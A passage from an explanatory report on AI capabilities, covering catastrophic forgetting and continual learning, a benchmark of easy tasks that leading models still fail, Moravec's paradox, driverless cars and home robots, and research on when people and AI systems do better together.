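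The network could do both tasks correctly with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1. Training on the new example alone never reaches these weights, because the error doesn't depend on the old task.

When a neural network learns a new task, it can lose what it learned before, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated it in 1989 by teaching a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two. After a few rounds of the second lesson, the network got most of the first wrong. Children who move on to new sums may get confused, but they don't lose the old ones like this. In an influential 1995 theory, James McClelland and colleagues proposed that the brain avoids the problem by storing new events quickly in the hippocampus and gradually replaying them to the rest of the cortex, mixed with older memories.

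Developers can do something similar by mixing old examples into new training, which would lead the two-weight network to the solution that serves both tasks. This requires keeping the old data and paying to train on it again. Another method, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds a penalty for changing important weights:

error = error on the new task + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

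Here θᵢ* is a weight's old value, θᵢ is its new one, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight. If the constant λ is too small, the old skill fades, and if it is too large, the network can hardly learn.

The type of training also matters. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning in mathematics damaged other skills less than imitation did. *RL's Razor*, a 2025 paper by Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal, offers a reason. It reports that a model forgets more the further its answers on the new task move from its earlier ones. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already produces, so it tends to change them less than training the model to copy someone else's answers does. Even so, Cheng and colleagues' Qwen got worse at some tasks after reinforcement learning.

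### Models that keep learning

Shenfeld and colleagues turned this idea into a training method in January 2026, in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. One copy of a model gets a question and a worked example in its context, and a second copy gets only the question. The second copy writes an answer, and training moves its word probabilities toward those of the first. In effect, training puts what the model can learn from its context into its weights, while keeping it close to its own way of answering. The model learned several skills in sequence without losing the earlier ones, whereas ordinary imitation training made it forget them. The method depends on the model being able to learn from the example in its context, and learning a few skills in sequence is still far from learning over years of work.

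*Learning to Discover at Test Time*, from the same month, describes a model that trains while it works on a single hard problem. Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues used reinforcement learning to adjust the weights of gpt-oss-120b after each batch of attempts. They improved on the best known results for a question in number theory and for some programs that run on graphics chips, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. They wanted one excellent solution, so it didn't matter what else the model forgot.

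A general assistant requires more care, and its developer has other reasons to be cautious about letting it learn after release. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, and withdrew it within a day because users had taught it to post abuse. Developers also test a model before release, and they know less about it once its weights start to change.

Some companies update a narrower model continually. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported in September 2025 that it was releasing new versions of its autocomplete model throughout the day, trained on which suggestions programmers had accepted. One version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% larger share of them. Programmers accept or reject each suggestion within seconds, whereas users of a general assistant seldom give such quick, clear feedback.

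## Failures at tasks most people find easy

GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people need, yet leading models still sometimes miscount the coffee mugs in a picture. Humanity's First Exam, a test by Kelly and colleagues, is designed to measure how often models fail at such easy tasks. It compares a model's capability ceiling (what it gets right in at least one of several tries) with its reliability floor (what it gets right every time, even when the task changes slightly).

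### How the researchers chose the questions

The test covers 20 simple skills, such as counting objects, reading charts and following formatting instructions. One task is to look at a picture of a group of mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. Another is to name the color of the third letter of each word on a neon sign with multicolored letters.

Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. The question also had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise, and so simple that a leading model would look absurd for failing it. They then wrote four variants of each question by changing details such as names, word order or layout. Each variant also had to draw a wrong answer from at least one model. This gave them 315 families of five questions.

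The researchers then removed 64 families because fewer than three out of four people had solved the original question. They removed another 115 because of ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or similar faults. Finally, they dropped one variant from each remaining family, which left 136 families of four, or 544 questions.

Because of this selection, a model that gets 3% of these questions wrong would probably get a smaller share of ordinary simple questions wrong. The selection also exaggerates progress. GPT-5.5, one of the five models used to choose the questions, gets 84.5% right on a single try, while GPT-6.2 Astra gets 97.8%. Part of that gap exists because the researchers collected GPT-5.5's mistakes. Comparisons among the 18 main models are fairer, since 16 of them came out after the questions were finished.

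### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Each model answered every question six times, without tools such as web search or code. If c of the six answers are right, the chance that a random four of them include at least one right answer is

ceiling = 1 − C(6 − c, 4) / C(6, 4)

and the chance that all four are right is

floor = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The two numbers separate quickly.

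| Right answers out of six | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |

A family's floor is the chance of getting all 16 answers right, calculated by multiplying the floors of its four questions. Its ceiling is the chance of getting at least one answer right. The top five models all had a ceiling of 100%. Their floors ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 85.8%.

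### Errors cluster in particular questions

If errors occurred at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would have a 61% chance (0.97¹⁶) of getting 16 answers in a row right. The top five models did much better than that. At the other extreme, a model might get each question either always right or always wrong. Repeating a question would then make no difference, and the chance would be 89% (0.97⁴). The table applies both calculations to five of the models.

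| Model | One try | Floor if errors were random | Floor if each question were always right or always wrong | Measured floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 91% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 84% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 76% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 69% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0.2% | 22% | 18.6% |

The measured floors are all close to the second calculation, so a model that fails a question once will probably fail it again. But failing one question is a poor predictor of failing the others in its family. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one question.

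Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the underlying ability, because they solve nearly every family of questions at least once. This reading is generous, since a model gets credit for a whole family if it can answer any one of its four questions. GPT-6.2 Astra fails about 11 of the 544 questions on essentially every try, and these account for almost all of its shortfall. For instance, it can count objects but may never count them correctly in a particular picture. Weaker models are more erratic. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model missed all six times and half from questions it sometimes got right.

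Different models also tend to fail the same questions. In one family of four questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, but the models had little trouble with the other three questions. The researchers had checked this family by hand, which makes an error in the answer key less likely. They did not give the variants to the human volunteers, though, so there is no direct evidence that people find this one easy.

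### People did not take the same test

The volunteers had only pen and paper or a plain notepad. They tried each original question once and none of its variants, so there is no human floor to compare with the models' floors.

The volunteers' 91% accuracy on the final set's original questions allows a rough estimate. If their errors were random, they would have a 21% chance of getting 16 answers right in a row. If each person always got a given question right or always got it wrong, the chance would be 68%. Both figures are below the top models' floors. The volunteers got only 80% right on all 315 original questions, before the researchers removed those that people found hardest.

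Many people would probably do worse than GPT-6.2 Astra under the same rule. The models' failures still matter. Many human errors were slips, such as leaving out a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence, and people can often catch these by checking their work, but a model that misreads a picture the same way six times out of six will not catch the mistake by trying again.

### Why pictures cause most of the errors

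An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to mistakes in visual perception, and a second judge from another company put the share at 72%. The share is high partly because 58% of the questions include an image. Even so, perception errors were about twice as common per image question as all other errors were per text question.

In 40% of the failed cases, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, were a recurring problem.

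Longer reasoning helped little. The table shows Gemini 4 Carbon's floor in each group of skills when it reasoned briefly (29 tokens on average) and at length (6,616).

| Skills | Brief reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and following procedures | 55.1% | 97.5% |
| Reasoning and language | 63.1% | 83.7% |
| Space and position | 67.9% | 73.1% |
| Vision | 66.8% | 69.9% |

The likely reason is how these models handle images. An encoder typically divides a picture into small patches and turns them into lists of numbers, which the language model then uses to write its answer. The model can check each step of its reasoning about a text against the exact words, but with a picture it mostly reasons in words about what has already been extracted. If the extracted information suggests five keys when there are six, further reasoning is unlikely to correct the count.

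Researchers have found problems at both stages. In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Shengbang Tong and colleagues collected pairs of pictures that look obviously different to people but nearly identical to a widely used encoder. People answered questions about both pictures in a pair correctly 96% of the time, compared with 39% for GPT-4V, then a leading model. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) found that encoders preserved enough information for simple tasks, such as counting where lines cross, but that the language models failed to use it. These results concern much older models, and Kelly and colleagues did not test which stage was at fault in the new ones.

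Some of these errors might disappear in everyday use, where models often have tools to crop and enlarge a picture and so can do something closer to taking a second look.

### Moravec's paradox

Machines were failing at tasks most people find easy long before language models. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

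Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have had to see and move to survive for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has built these abilities into large parts of the human brain. He called abstract thought a new trick, perhaps less than 100,000 years old. On this view, seeing feels easier than algebra because the brain is much better equipped for it and does the work unconsciously. An engineer who tries to copy both will find that seeing requires far more hidden processing.

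Moravec also thought computers lacked the computing power for this machinery. In 1998 he estimated that matching a human brain would take about 100 trillion instructions per second. A single AI chip can now perform several times that many simple operations per second, so a shortage of computing power is no longer a good explanation for the whole gap.

The paradox also depends partly on which examples people remember. Adding 2 and 3 is easy for both machines and people, and predicting earthquakes is hard for both, but nobody calls either of these a paradox.

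### Evolution or missing data

A rival explanation is that robots have too little data to learn from. The roboticist Ken Goldberg estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. Robots have no comparable record of physical work. In November 2025 the company Generalist AI announced a collection of 270,000 hours, or about 31 years, of robots and people handling objects, which was unusually large at the time.

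The two explanations are compatible, since evolution can be seen as the way people got their training data, but they predict different skills for machines to acquire first. If difficulty depends on evolutionary age, the oldest skills should be the hardest to copy, whereas if it depends on data, machines should do well wherever practice or examples are easy to get, however old the skill.

Walking is a useful test because it is an ancient skill but fairly easy to simulate. In 2022, researchers in Zurich reported that ANYmal, a four-legged robot trained in simulation, had hiked up a mountain path without falling, in slightly less time than is recommended for people. Recognizing faces is also an old skill, and programs trained on huge collections of labeled photographs now match specialists at comparing strangers' faces. Folding laundry is a more recent skill but is still difficult for robots.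 Cloth is hard to simulate, and nobody has billions of recordings of what hands feel when they fold it.

These cases favor the data explanation for predicting what machines will learn next. Moravec's account is still a good explanation of why people underestimate such tasks.

### Driverless cars in 2026

Driving combines perception and movement, and in some cities machines now do it more safely than people. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, published its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The human rate in the first row comes from Smart Cities Dive.

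| Crashes per million miles | Waymo's cars | Human drivers | Difference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious enough to report to police, 2021–2024 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% | IIHS |
| Any injury, through June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | Waymo |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle, through June 2026 | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | Waymo |
| Serious injury or death, through June 2026 | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | Waymo |

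The independent IIHS study found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost exactly the figure reported by Waymo, which has an interest in the result. The study's results were less favorable in some cities, with 35% fewer crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The difference in serious crashes is large but based on few events, about three where average drivers would have had about 58.

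Human drivers are very reliable. They average 4.06 crashes worth reporting per million miles, which means they drive almost 250,000 miles between them. Many of these crashes happen because someone was drunk, tired or distracted. A computer doesn't have these lapses, so on familiar streets the minimum reliability of Waymo's cars is higher than the average driver's.

Self-driving cars can handle far fewer conditions than human drivers can. Someone who learned to drive in Phoenix can rent a car in rural Norway and manage. According to Quartz (2026), the cars in Waymo's data travel only on urban roads mapped in advance, and Waymo's comparison with people leaves out freeways. Engineers call this Level 4 automation, which means that the car does all the driving under certain conditions. Level 5 would cover all conditions, and according to IIHS, no such car exists.

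Waymo's cars also make mistakes that few attentive people would make. In autumn 2025 they illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin about 20 times, some of them after Waymo's first attempt to fix the software. That December, a power cut in San Francisco turned off the traffic lights. The cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they often sent remote staff a request for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that some cars blocked the road while they waited.

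Tesla has much less evidence of safety. In *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, Compton (2026) writes that the company reported more than 380,000 miles without a human supervisor and with "zero notable incidents". By Waymo's human benchmark, an average driver would have a 92% chance of driving that far without a serious-injury crash and about a 24% chance of avoiding any injury crash. A clean record over so few miles is weak evidence that the cars are safer than people. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a critical analyst, uses federal crash reports to argue that Tesla's robotaxi crashes have since grown faster than its mileage.

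### Household robots

Robot vacuum cleaners have been on sale for more than 20 years, but building a robot that can do most of the chores in an unfamiliar home is much harder. The measurements below date from 2025, and newer robots may well do better.

In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, programs used a simulated robot to attempt 50 household tasks. The winner scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished work. Real robots did better at shorter tasks. Robots controlled by Meta's V-JEPA 2 model picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place in 65% to 80% of attempts. At 80% per object, and with no chance to correct mistakes, a robot would clear a table of ten objects only 11% of the time.

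The company 1X began taking orders that October for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried it, NEO took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher, even though a person was controlling it remotely. The robot's hands and sensors were a serious limitation, so better AI would solve only part of the problem.

Robots can be much more dependable when they practice one task. A version of a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, trained partly on its own attempts, made espresso for 13 hours. The company reported that the practice roughly halved failure rates on some of the hardest tasks.

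### LeCun's argument from robotics

LeCun thinks the lack of capable robots reveals a basic flaw in language models. At a conference in Paris in July 2026, he argued that these models are good at text but "completely useless" for signals such as video and readings from industrial sensors. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports that he gave this as the reason there are still no Level 5 cars or domestic robots, and why machines can't do what a ten-year-old or even a cat can.

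LeCun contrasts predicting text with predicting video. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is limited. A video has an enormous number of possible next frames, and most of their details are unpredictable, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. LeCun argues that a model that tries to generate every pixel wastes computation on these details. His alternative, JEPA, converts video into an abstract summary and predicts how the summary will change. It might predict that a cup will fall without predicting every reflection on its surface. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun's new company, AMI, raised about $1 billion to build models of this kind.

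LeCun also rejects the idea that data is the constraint. He estimates that a four-year-old has seen about as much data as a large language model reads (roughly 10¹⁴ bytes). Video on that scale is easy to find, since about every half hour people upload as many hours of video to YouTube as a four-year-old has been awake. V-JEPA 2 supports his view, because it learned from more than a million hours of video and needed only about 62 hours of robot recordings.

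One reply is that video is the wrong kind of data for much physical work. It shows a hand turning a key but not how hard the fingers pressed. The child in LeCun's comparison also spends four years touching things and finding out what happens. V-JEPA 2's tasks were simple tabletop tasks, so they don't show that video is enough for housework.

Physical Intelligence's π0.5, released in April 2025, was built on a model already trained on text and images from the internet. Robots using it could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never encountered, although they often made mistakes. When the company left web data out of the training, the robots got worse at handling unfamiliar kinds of objects, so the kind of knowledge language models have was useful in the physical world. Data from more homes also helped. After training on data from about 100 places, the model did about as well in the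 test homes as a version trained in those homes.

The lack of a Level 5 car is weaker evidence than LeCun suggests, because Level 5 requires a car to drive everywhere and in all conditions that a person could manage. Waymo's cars show that machines can interpret a busy street well enough to crash less often than people do. His argument is stronger about learning efficiency, since a teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours and no driverless car has come close to learning that quickly.

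A fairer test of LeCun's theory would be to train a JEPA model and a model like π0.5 on the same video and robot recordings, then count how many chores each finishes in the same unfamiliar homes.

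## When people and machines do better together

Leading models sometimes miscount objects that most people count correctly, while people make logical errors that leading models almost never make. A person and a model that fail at different things should be able to catch each other's mistakes. Researchers call it complementarity, or synergy, when the two together do better than either alone. This happens in experiments less often than the reasoning above suggests.

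### The conditions for complementarity

A person and a machine do better together than either does alone only if they make mistakes on different cases. Someone, usually the person, must also be good at judging which of them is right when they disagree.

Suppose a doctor and a program each check the same 100 scans for tumors. The doctor is right 80% of the time and the program 90%. Their errors are independent, so the program is as likely to misjudge a scan the doctor got right as one the doctor got wrong.

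| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 72 | 8 |
| Doctor wrong | 18 | 2 |

They disagree about 26 scans. Someone who always chose the right answer would get 98 scans right, missing only the two that both get wrong. A coin toss would settle half the disagreements correctly, for a total of 85, which is worse than the program alone. Always siding with the program would settle 18 of the 26 correctly and match its score of 90, so to beat the program, the pair must settle more than 18 correctly, or about 69%.

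*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a general version of this condition. The proof assumes that the machine is more accurate than the person and that the pair never rejects an answer both agree on. The pair then beats the machine if and only if the person is right more than half the times she overrides it. If the doctor overrides the program ten times and is right six times, the total rises to 92. If she is right only four times, it falls to 88. Overriding at random would be expected to lower the total, because she is right in only 31% of the disagreements.

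It is generous to assume that the doctor and the program make independent errors, since a blurred scan is hard for both. The next table keeps the doctor's accuracy at 80% and the program's at 90% but varies how many scans both get wrong.

| Scans that fool both | Disagreements | Perfect chooser's score | Share of disagreements the pair must exceed to beat the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 100 | 67% |
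| 2 (independent errors) | 26 | 98 | 69% |
| 5 | 20 | 95 | 75% |
| 8 | 14 | 92 | 86% |
| 10 | 10 | 90 | Impossible |

The more their mistakes overlap, the less the pair can gain by working together, and the harder any gain is to get. In the last row, the doctor misses every scan that the program misses, so she has nothing to add.

### How far errors overlap in practice

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) measured how much people's errors overlap with a model's on questions about facts, long documents, expert knowledge and deception. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, got 68.9% of the test questions right, and the majority answer of three to five people was right on 49.9%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, compared with about 15.5% if their errors had been independent. Some of the overlap comes from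 pooling easy subjects with very hard ones. On one set of expert-level questions, for example, both people and the model failed more than 80% of the time.

Always choosing correctly between the person's answer and the model's could have reached 77.8%. Xu and colleagues tried rules that used the person's answer when the model's reported confidence was low, but these reached only 69.3%, 0.4 points above the model alone. The rules helped little because the model's confidence was about as high when it was wrong as when it was right.

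Byun and Wilder (2026) found in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* that language models and people also tend to err in the same direction when they predict events and the results of experiments. Asking a model to concentrate on factors that others might have missed reduced the shared error but didn't reliably remove it.

Byun and Wilder also show why overlap is a particular problem for someone who doesn't know how good the model is. In their basic model, she can be sure that the AI's forecasts will improve hers only if

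γ < δ · Var(h | θ) / Var(h)

Here θ is the true value and h is her own forecast. The overlap, γ, is the largest plausible covariance between her errors and the AI's, and δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth. The fraction is the share of the variation in her forecasts that is error. If half of it is error, γ has to be less than half of δ. Without overlap, γ is zero and any guaranteed connection between the AI's forecasts and the truth is enough. If she knew exactly how good the AI was, she could gain from any new information it had, whatever the overlap.

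### Two large reviews of the evidence

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two groups' average scores. In October 2026 the same researchers published a second review in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents find and read new papers and update its results automatically.

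| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Evidence | 370 effects, 106 experiments | 1,955 effects, 420 papers |
| Pair compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI usually helps people, but a person and an AI together usually do worse than the better of the two alone. The two reviews share hardly any studies, which makes their agreement more convincing.

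The 2026 figure of −0.35 is less reliable than one would expect from a review this large. Only 54 of the experiments also tested the AI alone, and the figure shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers among them. The researchers checked little of the agents' work themselves. Comparing the combination with the better of the two is also a demanding test, because an organization often doesn't know in advance whether its staff or the AI will do better. When the two scores are close, picking the higher one afterward also favors whichever was lucky.

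In the 2024 review, the pair did worse than the better partner alone in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing or making images, the pair did slightly better (+0.19). That gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work has parts that suit each partner. A person can supply the idea for a picture and leave the AI to fill in the background. In most of the decision experiments, though, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person made the final choice.

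Relative skill made an even bigger difference. The pair did better than either partner alone when the person was more skilled (+0.46), but worse than the machine alone when the machine was more skilled (−0.54). One of the experiments, by Ángel Cabrera and colleagues, tested similar people on several tasks with equally accurate AI. The estimates in the last two columns of the table assume that errors are independent and that each question has two possible answers.

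| Task | Person | AI | Pair | Disagreements settled correctly | Needed to beat the better partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 86% | 61% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 60% | 69% |

The bar was only a little higher for the hotel reviews, so most of the difference came from how well people chose. The likely explanation, from Vaccaro and colleagues, is that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding that the AI has misjudged one.

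### Doctors who overrule the machine

Campagner and colleagues tested their condition on seven medical studies. In each, doctors made a diagnosis, received the AI's answer and then made a final decision. Some of the AI systems were real and others simulated. The last column comes from their counts of cases in which the doctor kept an answer the AI disagreed with.

| Study | Doctor alone | AI alone | Final decision | Overrides that were right |
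|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Endoscopy, inflamed tissue | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal growths | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

People and machines together did better than either alone in the three studies where most overrides were right, and in none of the others. The X-ray study had the largest gain, but it included only seven orthopedists and 12 images.

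The counts from Campagner and colleagues suggest that the four failures occurred because doctors resisted good and bad advice from the AI almost equally. The radiologists in the knee study, for example, kept their own answer in 91% of disagreements when the AI was wrong and in 84% when it was right. Campagner and colleagues describe the failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. That explanation fits their counts less well, because doctors in the four studies kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements.

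### The experiment with consultants

Trusting machines too much can do as much harm as stubbornness. In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4, then the leading language model, with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some with GPT-4, and some with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026) summarizes the results.

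In one set of 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants developed a new product and a plan to sell it. Those with the model completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of about 40% higher quality than those without it.

The researchers designed the other task, a business case, so that the model would fail at it. Consultants had to combine figures from a spreadsheet with information from interviews. Without AI, 84.5% reached the correct answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI. On average, at least 19 in every 100 consultants who used GPT-4 got the case wrong when they would have got it right alone.

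The experiment shows that skilled professionals, working on problems from their own field, could not reliably tell which of two tasks GPT-4 would get wrong. It doesn't show how often such losses happen in ordinary work, because the researchers chose a case that GPT-4 would fail. Newer models could probably solve that case.

### Chess teams

Chess has the longest record of people and machines playing as a team. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in which both could consult a chess program. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The programs protected both players from tactical blunders, which took away much of Kasparov's advantage.

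Online tournaments later allowed any combination of people and programs. Two American amateurs won the first major one in 2005, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were experts at using chess software, so they knew when to question a program's advice and how to check it. That same year Arno Nickel, a grandmaster of correspondence chess, won two games and drew one against Hydra, then one of the strongest chess computers.

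Both conditions for complementarity held at the time. The programs rarely missed a short sequence of captures but often misjudged slow plans whose results lay further ahead than they could search. Strong players had the opposite weaknesses and knew where the programs went wrong.

The advantage faded as the programs improved. By 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen and others doubted that teams were still much better than programs alone. In a 2017 tournament open to both, a program took first place, and the best human-computer team came third. That result could have been a fluke, and Kasparov still said that year that a team with the right operator could beat the best machine. But programs have become much stronger since, and a person who overrides Stockfish 18 will almost always choose a worse move. A team can match the program by copying its moves, but then the human player adds nothing.

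### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

A Swedish trial divided the work differently and had a better result. In standard screening there, two radiologists read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*). One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

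| | With AI support | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who got a correct all-clear | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The AI-supported group missed about a quarter fewer cancers at screening, with no more false alarms. The difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance, since the data fit anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. Interim results had already shown a 44% drop in radiologists' reading workload, as ecancer reported in January 2026. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that, among the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. In a later analysis, the increase reached 29%.

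This is strong evidence that radiologists with AI can beat radiologists without it. It isn't proof of complementarity, because the trial had no group in which AI worked alone. A British study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, suggests that this comparison would be close. Google's system found 54.1% of cancers on its own, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read the same mammograms, and gave slightly more false alarms. (Both percentages are low because they include cancers that appeared up to 39 months later.)

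The Swedish design relies little on the kind of judgment that people find hard. The score determined which mammograms got a second look, so nobody had to guess. Such scores can be informative, unlike GPT-5-mini's reports of its own confidence. In tests on past mammograms, an older version of one such system gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 45.0% of those that appeared between screenings, so radiologists still had to read the other mammograms carefully.

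### Conversation instead of advice

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analyzes data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o alone got 71%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by about 24 percentage points, so together they did better than either did alone. Even a weak model that got only 39% right alone raised people's accuracy by 16 points.

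People also improved on questions that the model could not solve alone, so they were not just copying its answers. A conversation gives the model several tries and new information from the person, which may explain part of the gain. All the questions were multiple choice, and both models are now old.

Riedl and Weidmann ran the same analysis on an earlier experiment in which 1,621 people saw a recommendation and an explanation but could not reply. The pairs achieved 21% to 38% of the gain a perfect chooser would have made. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. The two experiments used different questions and different AI, so conversation may not fully explain the difference in results. Still, asking a follow-up question is a plausible way to find out whether an answer is correct.

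### Why people misjudge where a model will fail

People expect a model's abilities to go together as a person's do. Someone who can prove a theorem can also count the keys on a ring, so a user who has watched a model prove a theorem may see no reason to check its count. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues collected about 19,000 examples of how people draw such conclusions. They found that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse than a less capable one on the tasks people choose to give it, because its successes lead people to trust it with tasks it does badly.

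Users are slow to learn from experience when a model is likely to be wrong. If a model is right 97% of the time, a user meets about one error in every 33 answers, and she learns from it only if she checks that answer. A wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one. The next version of the model may then fail on different questions.

People also take agreement as stronger evidence than it is. If a doctor and a program both mistake the same shadow for a tumor, the program's answer tells her little that is new, but it feels like confirmation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats overlapping evidence as independent. Her expected error is

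1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The three τs are the precision of her background knowledge, of her own evidence and of the AI's evidence, and λ measures the overlap. With precisions of 1, 2 and 4, the AI alone has an expected error of 1/5, or 0.20. The pair's expected error is 1/7, or 0.14, without overlap, but it rises to 0.22 when λ is 0.5. The person would then do better to accept the AI's answer and ignore her own.

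### What helps

Deciding in advance who does what seems to help. In the 2026 review, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, and the researchers compared many features of the experiments, but it fits the Swedish trial. Splitting a task doesn't always work. When Xu and colleagues broke questions into smaller ones and gave people the ones the model was unsure of, accuracy rose by 10 points on factual searches and 25 on questions about long passages. Accuracy didn't improve in detecting deception, perhaps because a lie is hard to recognize in fragments.

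Telling people where a system fails can also help. Cabrera and colleagues told some participants how accurate an AI was on particular types of case, and found that this could help people catch its errors and rely on it when it was more accurate.

AI explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 review, but in the 2026 review people gained more from AI that gave explanations. A persuasive explanation can also lead people to accept a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers, with reasons for each, on questions where its confidence was low. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%, a gap of less than one question in the test set. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller rise could be due to chance.

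Some people are better than others at working with AI. Riedl and Weidmann found that this skill is partly separate from the ability to solve problems alone. People whose messages showed that they were considering what information the model had and what else it needed did better when working with it, but not when working alone. This suggests that training could help, but the study didn't test that.

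A group can also avoid relying on one person's judgment by voting. If two doctors who are right 80% of the time vote with a program that is right 90% of the time, and all their errors are independent, the majority is right 92.8% of the time. Three such doctors without the program would reach 89.6%. Doctors with similar training will share some mistakes, so each extra doctor helps less in practice. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and models did best, because people and models made different errors.

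### Does complementarity shrink as models improve?

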